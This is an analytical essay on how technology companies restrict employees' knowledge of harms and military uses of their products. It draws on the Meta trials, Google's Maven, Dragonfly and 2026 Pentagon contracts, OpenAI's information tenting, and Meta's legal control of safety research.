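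Suppose a team at a social media company tests a reminder that tells teenagers to take a break. Half of the teenagers get the reminder, and they average 57 minutes a day on the app, compared with 60 for the rest. The reminder has done what it should, but the team's dashboard shows a 5% fall in engagement. If the teenagers spent those three minutes asleep, the dashboard doesn't record it. A new engineer who sees only those figures would reasonably conclude that the reminder had made the product worse.

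A similar case came up in August 2026 at a federal trial in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to addict children. George Volichenko, a data scientist, joined the Instagram team responsible for users' mental wellbeing in April 2022 and left the following February. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that soon after he arrived, he had to find out what share of teenagers used Take a Break, a feature that suggests a ten-minute pause to anyone who has been scrolling for a certain time. Users had to switch it on themselves, and about two in every thousand teenagers who used Instagram each week did so.

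His team wanted Instagram to switch the reminder on by default. According to MLex's courtroom report (2026), the team thought it unrealistic to ask for this for all teenagers, so it proposed the change only for thirteen-year-olds joining the app. Leadership refused even that. Volichenko said this was because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026). Those metrics cover how long and how often people use Meta's products. He told the jury that if the metrics fell sharply, several levels of management would have to report the fall upwards and explain it.

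Accounts of the testimony differ slightly. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* names Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, as the feature leadership would not switch on for younger teenagers. The team may well have proposed both features.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, answered in court that Meta had tried. "Most teens didn't want it," he said of the reminder, according to The Jerusalem Post, but Instagram went ahead anyway. In late 2024 the company made it the default on all teenagers' accounts, and Mosseri called the earlier low uptake "entirely moot" (Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026)). He added that the reminder was one of many safety features and that no single feature was a complete solution. A lawyer for the states replied that Meta had changed the default only after the states sued in 2023.

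Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had made a more general argument at another trial in February, asking why people would keep using a product if they were having a bad experience (Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026)). If he is right, engagement is a reasonable measure of whether a product is good for people, and a team that watches only engagement will eventually notice any serious harm. The argument works well for an app that crashes, but less well for one that people open out of habit and wish they used less, because the habit keeps engagement high.

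Volichenko testified for the states, though under subpoena. The jury never had to decide whether to believe him because Meta settled for $17 billion two days after he first took the stand (Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). Even on his account, the managers who refused the proposal knew about the problem because a team was telling them about it. The targets penalised reporting one kind of bad news and did not measure the other.

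The effect on knowledge was probably greater among lower-ranking staff and other teams. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, told the court that he did not know the uptake figures for the two features, according to SBS, and the judge appeared stunned. Witnesses in lawsuits have reasons to be careful about what they remember, but if he was right, a senior designer did not know how few teenagers used features that his colleagues had measured. An engineer who relied on the company's launch announcement would have been worse informed, because it reported that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but not how few had set them.

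### When ethics has its own department

A company can respond to this by hiring people to look after ethics. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who did this work, either as part of their formal role or as a personal mission. All of them worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. They found it hard to say where in the company their work belonged, because legal, policy, research, safety, content moderation and product design already handled parts of it. At nearly every meeting of these staff that the researchers attended, people discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual performance reviews.

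*Owning Ethics* argues that companies absorb ethics into their existing ways of thinking, treating it as a technical problem with a checklist or a way to avoid losing money. Metcalf and colleagues do not describe ethics teams as silos, and one of their interviewees gave talks, ran workshops and promoted ethics throughout her company's internal channels. Still, their account makes it easy to see how an ethics team could become a silo. If its members have no say in how the company rewards product teams, those teams have little reason to talk to them before a launch, and the ethics staff see only what someone submits for review.

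A separate team also gives other employees a reason to stop looking for a product's wider effects. Some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed treated ethics paperwork as a chore to finish before releasing their code. One company had a contractor write the first model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. At another, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessment without combining their knowledge with that of colleagues who worked with customers. A researcher whose job was to talk to customers said the assessment was not his role, although he thought he might have had something useful to add.

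Metcalf and colleagues draw a comparison with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and, in doing so, gradually came to accept signs of danger as normal. Similarly, a product team that has passed twenty ethics reviews could take the twenty-first as proof that nothing is wrong.

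Instagram's wellbeing team, by contrast, could see the harm but could do little about it. Its members designed features and measured the results, but others decided whether the features would be on by default. Volichenko testified that when he worried about the low uptake, his manager told him not to, because the team existed partly to protect the company against upcoming lawsuits. Meta has presented the same features in court as evidence that it takes safety seriously. The manager's remark is known only from Volichenko, and it need not mean that the work was a sham, because a team can protect a company from lawsuits by making its product safer. Volichenko took it that way and resigned soon afterwards.

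Even when a company acts on an ethical concern, the people who built the product may learn little from it. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about the products they chose not to launch. An engineer interviewed by Widder and Nafus learned from an executive announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but would have liked the chance to be involved, which might have taught him what to look for in the next contract.

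## Secret projects and classified contracts

Employees may also know little about a colleague's project because managers are keeping it secret. Three such projects from 2017 and 2018 are unusually well documented because employees objected to them and talked to reporters. One was at Clarifai, an AI start-up in New York, and two were at Google.

### How managers hide a project

Suppose the mapping company wins a contract to track phones for a border agency and its managers want to keep it secret. They give the project a code name, such as Heron. Colleagues can see the name on calendars and in requests for server space, and even book rooms for the project, without learning that it involves a border.

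The managers also draw up a list of people who may open Heron's documents and code. In a company with open files, this list is the main safeguard, because anyone curious about the name could otherwise look it up. The team may then move into its own room, where people passing by cannot read the whiteboard. Even within the team, managers can limit each person to one part of the job, so a programmer asked to make the service more accurate in open country may think it is an ordinary technical request.

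The engineers who maintain the location service can stay off the list, because Heron can use the service just as any other app can. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who helped keep Google's systems running, thought most engineers there would find it very hard to be sure they were not contributing to a project they objected to. The Bend Bulletin's *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the example of Colossus, a storage system that Google's search engine, maps and email all use.

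### Clarifai's closed room

In 2017 a small team at Clarifai began working in a private room with paper over the windows. Colleagues nicknamed it "The Chamber of Secrets". Three people familiar with the project told The New York Times that even the eight engineers and researchers inside did not fully understand what they were working on. When employees asked about it in meetings, the chief executive, Matt Zeiler, said it was a government project involving "analytics" or "surveillance" and that it would save lives.

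Employees learned from documents on Clarifai's internal systems that the company had won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Paper on the windows had kept people from looking in, but employees could still read the files. According to three people, one engineer left the project immediately after a meeting with the Defense Department where people talked frankly about killing.

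A Clarifai spokesman gave a different account. He said the company had met with the chosen staff at the start to explain the work, that every member of the team had agreed to do it, and that two people who declined had moved to other projects.

Both accounts could be largely true. Someone can agree to join a project after a briefing about government analytics and still not realise what the analytics are for. Zeiler's description was arguably accurate, since Maven did analyse surveillance footage and its supporters could well have believed it would save lives. But the description gave employees little reason to think of drone strikes.

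### Project Maven at Google

Google began working on Maven in late 2017, helping to build software that labelled buildings, vehicles and other objects in drone footage so that Air Force analysts could pick out targets. The Intercept (2019) describes months of secrecy around the contract, though it is unclear how many Google employees knew about it.

The rest of the company heard about the project from colleagues. Information about it appeared on an internal mailing list about a week before the press reported it in early March 2018, and set off a furious discussion, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018). An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, also drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an account of the protests carried by the AI Now Institute. Google's openness had worked roughly as its defenders said it should, since employees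 found out what their company was doing and argued about it on its own systems.

Over 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and a dozen engineers resigned, as BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* reports. Laura Nolan was among those who left. More than 100 students at Stanford, MIT and other colleges pledged to turn down job interviews with Google. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, and it later published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons.

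Google had about 88,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in twenty signed. The petition does not show what the others thought, because some will have approved of the contract and others may have been afraid to sign or never seen the petition. The protest changed what Google did, but it had less effect on Maven itself because Google worked with the Pentagon to hand over the work.

The Intercept (2019) found that crowd workers outside Google had unknowingly helped to build Maven. These workers do short, repetitive tasks on websites that pay as little as $1 an hour. A representative of Figure Eight, the company that supplied them, told AI Business (2019) that the workers who labelled the images did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said this was normal, because customers could choose whether to identify themselves and mostly did not. He also said he was unaware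 of any ethical concerns from the workers, but they would have had little reason to raise any if they did not know who the customer was.

### Project Dragonfly

While some of its staff were protesting about Maven, Google was building a search app for China under the code name Dragonfly. The app would have removed results about human rights, democracy and peaceful protest to comply with Chinese censorship, and would have linked people's searches to their phone numbers. A few executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing it in 2016, and engineers joined in early 2017.

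The fullest account of the secrecy around Dragonfly is The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018). It relies on four people who worked on the project. Three were still at Google and stayed anonymous, and the fourth, Yonatan Zunger, had been one of the company's leading engineers. Google declined to answer questions for the article.

According to these sources, only a few hundred employees knew about the censorship plan. Executives often discussed it only verbally and took no notes at high-level meetings. Managers told some staff they could lose their jobs for discussing it with colleagues outside the project. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, also kept the project's teams apart, so they had to communicate through his staff even about technical matters. Zunger said this was highly unusual, because people at Google normally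 talked freely within a project even when the work was extremely confidential.

The restrictions affected people whose job was to check the product. Google requires legal, privacy and security teams to review everything it launches, and in January 2017 it asked Zunger to write Dragonfly's privacy review. By Zunger's account, when Beaumont heard what the reviewers wanted to examine, such as whether Chinese users would control their own data, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions". The review concluded that the Chinese government would expect Google to work as part of its system of policing and surveillance. Zunger planned to present it to Pichai and other senior leaders, but the meeting took place in June 2017 without anyone telling him, which he believed was deliberate. By then he had accepted a job elsewhere.

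Information about the project may not have reached the top of Google either, whereas Groves knew about every part of the Manhattan Project. Beaumont told staff that co-founder Sergey Brin supported a return to China, but they were not allowed to discuss the project with Brin or other senior leaders. After the story broke, Brin told employees that he had known nothing about the project. Two people who worked on it suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure them, though they were guessing.

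Dragonfly stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept revealed it in August 2018. Most Google employees learned about it from the news, and some discovered that their own work had gone into it. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, worked on making Google's search engine handle more languages. He didn't think his research could be connected to Dragonfly until he noticed that someone had added Chinese to his project's list of languages. He asked Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, whether his work would contribute to censorship and surveillance. Dean asked whether Google should leave the United States too, since it also complied with surveillance requests there. Poulson resigned the next day.

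About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter that was mainly about the secrecy. They wrote that "we do not have the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" (Gizmodo, *Here's the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest*). They asked for an ethics review that included ordinary employees, and for enough openness that each person could make an ethical choice about what to work on.

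Insiders also made this complaint. One engineer transferred to another team because a vice president would tell him nothing about Dragonfly until he agreed to keep it secret, which would have prevented him from discussing it with colleagues before deciding whether to do the work. Another wrote that the secrecy bothered him more than the project's details.

According to The Intercept, Google's managers responded to the leak by cutting off internal access to the code and some documents, and told employees who asked that they could not share details.

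Pichai defended project secrecy in general at a staff meeting that month. He said Google had always had confidential projects, though people were more likely to hear about them when the company was small, and that openness could cause problems while a team was still exploring an idea. Dean showed Poulson a draft company email that added customers' confidentiality as a reason. Both reasons are fair for many projects, but they fit Dragonfly less well, because staff had instructions to prepare for a launch as early as January 2019 and Google was building the product for itself rather than for a customer.

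One current employee gave The Intercept a different explanation, saying that leadership's "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations". If the employee is right, this is strong evidence that the company kept employees from knowing, and it suggests that managers expected enough of them to act differently if they knew. The remark comes from a single anonymous critic, but Zunger independently thought the restrictions were meant to prevent objections.

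The letter and an internal dispute over privacy both helped to stop Dragonfly. The project's engineers had taken real searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, and checked which of Google's results for them the Chinese authorities blocked. This gave them a list of thousands of sites that the app would have to hide. Google's rules required its privacy staff to review any such analysis of people's searches, but the staff first learned of this one from the press. They confronted the executives in charge, and the engineers lost access to the data.

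The engineers had to use Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, which were too different to be much use. Several groups moved to other work. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) attributes the collapse mainly to this dispute, though two of its sources also credited the leaks and the backlash. Google told a Senate hearing in July 2019 that it had terminated the project (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*).

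The privacy team was much smaller than the group that signed the letter, but it had the authority to block the use of data. The executives would probably have lost less time if they had told the team at the start.

### How Google changed its rules

Google's staff had learned about Maven through the company's internal mailing lists and had used those lists to organise against Dragonfly. Over the following two years, the company restricted what employees could read and where they could discuss it.

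In May 2019 Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, emailed all staff to remind them that they could be fired for opening "need to know" documents without permission. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*, the policy dated from 2007, but Google had revised it the previous October without emailing anyone. Employees complained that these documents were not always labelled, so they could break the rule by accident. A few days later Walker explained that Google typically fired people only for intentional violations that led to leaks, endangered users' privacy or harmed colleagues. One employee thought organising against Maven would have been much harder under such a policy.

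Google also curtailed the weekly meeting at which anyone could question the founders. Executives stopped taking live questions, and in November 2019 Pichai made the meeting monthly and limited it to product and business strategy, NDTV reports. He blamed a "coordinated effort" to share what people said there with outsiders. Laura Nolan later said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

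That same month Walker argued in a company newsletter that Google had outgrown its old openness, because it is harder to give more than 100,000 people the full context on everything. Brooks's experience supports him, but Google was restricting employees' right to look things up, and having that right takes none of their time unless they choose to use it.

A group of programmers protested with a tool that emailed Walker every time a participating employee opened any document. *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) also describes how Google fired four engineers in November 2019 for what it called "systematic searches" of other employees' work. The four said they had been campaigning against Google's dealings with US Customs and Border Protection, and denied breaking the rules. One of them, Rebecca Rivers, said she had typed the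 initials of the agency and of Google's cloud service into an internal site open to all staff. Google disputed this account and accused one of the four of tracking a colleague's calendar.

Some employees told Gallagher and Bergen that they were now afraid to open documents from other teams in case Google punished them. Google called the fear unfounded. Even if it is, an employee who avoids a document out of fear learns no more from it than one without access, and a log of refused requests would not record her avoidance.

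Google also had a commercial reason for the change, because it was selling more cloud services to businesses, which expect a supplier to protect their data and keep their projects confidential. Some employees welcomed a quieter workplace, and one wrote on an internal message board that people wanted to do their jobs without a new cycle of outrage every few days.

### What a classified network adds

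At Clarifai and Google, employees got round the secrecy by reading a file, asking a colleague or talking to a reporter, though they risked their jobs. Secrecy on a classified network is much harder to get round, because the customer controls the network, the supplier's staff need a security clearance to use it, and leaking what is on it can be a crime.

When an ordinary business uses an AI model over the internet, its requests usually pass through the supplier's computers, where the supplier can keep records, subject to its privacy terms, and look for signs of misuse. On a classified network, the government can run the model on machines with no outside connection, so the records of what people ask it can stay with the government. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that Google got approval in 2025 to run such a disconnected system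 for Defense Department work at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's label for networks that hold secret information.

A supplier's employee with a clearance may see part of what happens, for example while installing the system. She cannot legally tell uncleared colleagues what she saw, even if they built the model and would recognise a dangerous mistake. The researchers and guards in the power-plant example faced no such legal barrier.

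The government has good reasons for secrecy, since an enemy could learn a lot from the questions military analysts ask. Senior defence officials also argue that the military should be free to use commercial AI in any lawful situation, and many people would rather leave that decision to an elected government than to a company's engineers. But secrecy leaves employees unable to check how their work is used, even if their employer would like to be open.

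In their 2018 letter about Dragonfly, Google employees also asked for an ethical assessment of "Airgap GCP", a version of Google's cloud cut off from other networks.

### Google's classified contract of 2026

In February 2025 Google revised its principles to remove a promise not to develop AI for weapons. By early 2026 it was discussing with the Pentagon whether to put its Gemini models on classified networks. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, another AI company, which wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

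More than 600 employees of Google's cloud business and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai in April asking him to refuse all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that at least 18 senior staff signed, including vice presidents. The letter also asked Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees.

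The 2018 letter asked Google to tell employees what it was building. By 2026 the signatories thought Google itself might not know how the military used its models, so they asked it not to sell them for classified use.

Google signed the agreement hours after the letter became public, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the other seven as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and describes the purpose as "lawful operational use".

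Google has not published its contract, but according to press reports it allows the government to use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. It also says that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts quoted by Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, said that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google has to remove any safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, but OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

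Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had campaigned against the deal and later resigned, read the terms the same way and wrote that Google could not veto any use.

Staff heard about the contract unevenly. DeepMind had told employees at an internal meeting in January that such agreements were coming. But about a week after the signing, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues still did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it. The closest it came was an internal memo about responsible AI and military partnerships that did not acknowledge the agreement. If the researcher is right, Google was sharing information selectively with staff even though newspapers had reported the contract. Some employees had not heard of the protest letter either, although it had about a thousand signatures by then.

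The researcher also regretted that improvements he had worked on might now help harm people, with too little oversight. He could not say whether they had, and he probably never will be able to, because the network is classified.

### The resignations

This time Google did not back down, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. DeepMind's British staff began a union campaign (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026), and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). René Mayrhofer, a Google director who left in June, said that nobody had debated the agreement or communicated it within the company (Business Today, 2026).

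Two researchers resigned from DeepMind in October. Andreas Kirsch, who in April had called himself "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto how the Pentagon used its AI and "limited visibility into how it's being deployed". Kirsch was an AI researcher and may not have known everything that Google had negotiated. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reproduces much of the BBC's report.

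Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped work the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and formally left on 20 October. She spoke publicly even though her contract restricted her from criticising Google.

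Her objections had begun with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she knew "nothing" about it when she joined in May 2023. Google had signed the contract two years earlier, and the press had covered it, so Google can hardly have hidden its existence from her. She learned more while on maternity leave during the war in Gaza. When she returned in August 2025, she asked for a discussion of Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels, and by her account someone deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking a rule against aggressive language.

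In 2023 she did not know about a contract that she could have read about in a newspaper, and in 2025 her managers made it harder for her to tell colleagues about it. Under the classified contract of 2026, she could not learn what the Pentagon did with the models from either a newspaper or her managers.

Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes checking them against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. It added that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. A review before signing can establish what a customer intends and agrees to, but not whether the customer will keep to the agreement. On a classified network, Google may have to rely on the customer's word for that.

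### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and in September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

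Smith said that the investigators had looked at Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data, and he thanked The Guardian for reporting things about the use of Microsoft's product that the company could not have found out for itself. Google's privacy team had similarly learned about 265.com from a newspaper.

Some of Microsoft's employees in Israel may have known more than headquarters did about how Unit 8200 used Azure. The Guardian reported that senior executives feared some of them had not been open about this when the company questioned them for its first review. The employees may have chosen to withhold information, or Israeli secrecy law may have prevented them from sharing it. A review that relies on questioning staff would miss that information in either case.

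### Guarding AI models from theft

AI companies also restrict what employees know to keep their models and methods from leaking. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. Some methods are also valuable, and short enough for an employee to remember. The loss from one leak (L in the earlier example) may be billions of dollars, so a company may refuse access even to people it trusts almost completely. Theft by a hostile government also harms the public.

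In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits knowledge of a project to the people on its list. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was also inside the "tent" before discussing the project in a shared office. The company also kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks. It had tightened its security after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained the model on output from OpenAI's own models.

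Tents don't stop a competitor from copying a model by collecting its output, because that takes only a customer account. They help against spies and departing employees, but they make it harder for colleagues to help one another, as Rønde's model would predict.

The security argument justifies restricting some kinds of information better than others. A thief would want the weights and the training methods, which most employees can do without. A list of the ways people misuse the model would be far less useful to a competitor, so protecting the weights is a poor reason for keeping that list from staff. A project tent is harder to judge, since it can hide both what a new model can do and how the company built it. A safety researcher outside the tent might not learn about a dangerous ability until the model is nearly ready for release.

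## Control of internal research on harm

A list of the ways people misuse a product is of little use to a competitor but could be very useful to someone suing the company. Managers therefore have a reason unrelated to theft to control research on harm, and they can do so before anyone has done the research.

### Why a finding can cost more than it is worth

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a stage called discovery. Suppose a man uses an app built on the mapping company's location service to follow his former wife, and she sues the mapping company. Her lawyers can ask for the researcher's report on people who follow former partners, the slides that summarised it and managers' emails about it.

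If a company's internal report links its service to a kind of harm, the report would help a person suing over that harm prove that the service contributes to it and that the company knew about the danger. Proof that the company knew can support punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Courts usually award them only for serious misconduct, such as consciously disregarding people's safety. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that because victims normally have to prove that a product caused their injury, a manufacturer that never tests its products can be safer from lawsuits than one that does.

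Some laws apply only if a company knows a particular fact. Under the US children's online privacy law, COPPA, the operator of a website that is not aimed at children needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data only if the operator actually knows that the user is under 13. A survey that asks users their age can therefore create legal duties as well as evidence.

Suppose the mapping company's managers already suspect that people use the service for stalking, and that a $200,000 study would confirm it. They think there is a 10% chance that victims will sue and win. If they lose, they expect to pay $20 million in damages without a study, or $60 million if they did one and ignored it. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of $2 million, compared with $6.2 million for doing the study and ignoring it. They could also do the study and fix the problem for $3 million, which would cut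 the chance of paying $20 million in damages to 2% and bring the total expected cost to $3.6 million. The cheapest choice is not to do the study.

If the fix cost only $1 million, the company's best choice would be to study and fix the problem, for a total of $1.6 million. A company that expects a cheap fix therefore has good reason to look for problems. The incentive to avoid research is strongest when the fix would be expensive, for instance because it would reduce the time people spend on the product.

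### What a lawyer's involvement changes

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice from a lawyer. It exists so that people will be frank with their lawyers. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell their company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts.

If the mapping company's researcher emails a lawyer to ask whether her findings put the company in breach of the law, the email is probably privileged. The findings do not become privileged just because she attached them. The company has a better claim to privilege over the findings if a lawyer commissioned the study to give legal advice.

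Legal privilege also affects who inside the company may read the report. A company can lose privilege if it circulates a lawyer's advice to employees who do not need it, so a careful lawyer will tell the researcher not to post her report on an internal forum. As a result, the engineer who maintains the location service never sees it, though she could have made stalking harder. The lawyer may have been following the ordinary rules for keeping a document out of court, with no wish to hide it from her.

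Labelling an email "privileged" does not make it privileged. American courts also recognise a crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege if a client used the lawyer's advice to commit or conceal a crime or fraud.

### Haugen's leak

Researchers at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, sometimes met resistance even before the company had a major leak. In 2020 they worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, according to a court filing by American school districts that Reuters reported in November 2025. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, but Facebook ended the project without publishing the result. An employee compared this to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped because the method was flawed. The objection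 has some merit, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better.

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left Facebook in 2021. She could do so because the company let staff read much of one another's work. On 14 September, The Wall Street Journal used her documents to report on the company's research into Instagram and teenagers. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they were unhappy with their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the newspaper had taken the research out of context. One slide covered twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For all of them except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse.

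The next day, Mark Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to say that recent events had made him consider changing "our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email, whose subject line included the words "privileged and confidential", became public in early 2026 after New Mexico's attorney general had obtained it for a lawsuit. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a reprint of an article from The Verge, quotes much of it.

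Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube was deliberately avoiding the subject, while Twitter and Snap might lack the money to study it. He believed Meta deserved praise for its research, but that the press was more likely to use the findings to accuse it of doing too little. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* presents this as a call for less research. In the passages The Verge quotes, however, he asks whether to change the approach and has not yet proposed anything.

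Most of his colleagues wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called this "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting research to subjects where there was a clear correlation between a problem and the use of Meta's products. That rule would be hard to follow, since it usually takes research to find such a correlation. Guy Rosen, who led the company's work on safety, listed several options a few days later. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied highly sensitive subjects, so that the company could better restrict access to their work. The most extreme was to disband those teams and pay outsiders to do the research when necessary.

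The executives chose the mildest option. They planned to announce it after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress that December. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and make him look as if he had been hiding something, and Meta announced it before he testified. In October, according to The New York Times, the company had also closed some internal discussion groups about safety and elections to employees who did not work on those subjects.

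These emails show that top managers decided to limit what other employees could read about harm to prevent leaks. They do not show that anyone ordered an end to research on harm, and executives rejected the option closest to that. Stone told The Verge that Meta was proud of its research and had used it to create safer accounts for teenagers.

### What Sattizahn and Savage told the Senate

On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee (transcribed in Rev's *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*). In their last roles at the company, both studied its virtual reality headsets, which put the wearer in a simulated world where strangers can approach and speak to them.

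Savage said that when she joined the virtual reality team in 2022, she was the first person whose job was to find out whether its software was safe for children. Meta assigned a lawyer to review everything she did. She said she was told not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing, and was made to feel that she would risk her job if she insisted. She could not tell the senators what percentage of children had come to harm, because Meta had not let her study it.

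Savage had also proposed research on how to establish users' real ages. Meta's chief technology officer approved it, with a budget of more than $1 million, but somebody then cancelled it without explanation. Savage inferred that it was Zuckerberg, because she believed only he could have overruled the technology officer. She also inferred that he did so because Meta would otherwise have had to close so many children's accounts that its user numbers would fall.

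Sattizahn said that Meta's controls continued after a study had begun. He said that lawyers required researchers to collect data through outside contractors, so that the contractors could erase anything too sensitive before Meta received it. During a research visit to a family in Germany, a boy said that strangers had asked his younger brother, who was eight or nine, for nude photographs. According to Sattizahn, Meta then told the researchers to delete their notes and recordings.

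He also said that lawyers went through his finished reports with him and told him which slides and lines to remove. Researchers must delete the underlying data within 90 days to protect the privacy of the people they study, so findings that lawyers cut from a report were soon lost. After one survey found that women suffered emotional and psychological harm in virtual reality, lawyers told him he could never run it again unless he removed the questions that led to that finding.

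Sattizahn said that Meta's lawyers had told him dozens of times that they did not want such data because, if outsiders audited the company, they would discover that it had known about the harm. This is the most direct account of the incentive from anyone who worked there, but it is one side's memory of conversations, and the lawyers have not given their version under oath.

### The documents and Meta's reply

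The two witnesses and four other people gave documents to Congress. A week after the hearing, ten senators from both parties described some of these documents in a letter to Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2025). They wrote that Meta's "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and human trafficking, and that researchers were told not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. When staff asked why Meta had refused a proposal, its lawyers reportedly cited regulatory concerns and the company's reputation.

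Universities, too, require extra review of research on suicide, because a careless question can hurt the person who answers it. Their reviewers are supposed to protect the participants, but the senators' account suggests that Meta's reviewers were also protecting Meta. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two purposes apart, since either could lead a reviewer to remove a question about body image.

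At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out messages from a Meta lawyer that The Washington Post had published the day before. The lawyer advised a researcher to phrase a question so that participants "do not volunteer information about users under 13". She also asked whether he had directly asked adults if their children used the headsets. He had not, and she replied, "Okay, that's great."

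The same article describes another occasion, when a lawyer advised researchers that they could not destroy answers they had already collected but could get fewer such answers in future. The advice about future answers supports the witnesses' claim that lawyers steered research away from harm, but the advice against destroying existing ones counts against the claim that lawyers routinely had evidence destroyed, at least in that instance.

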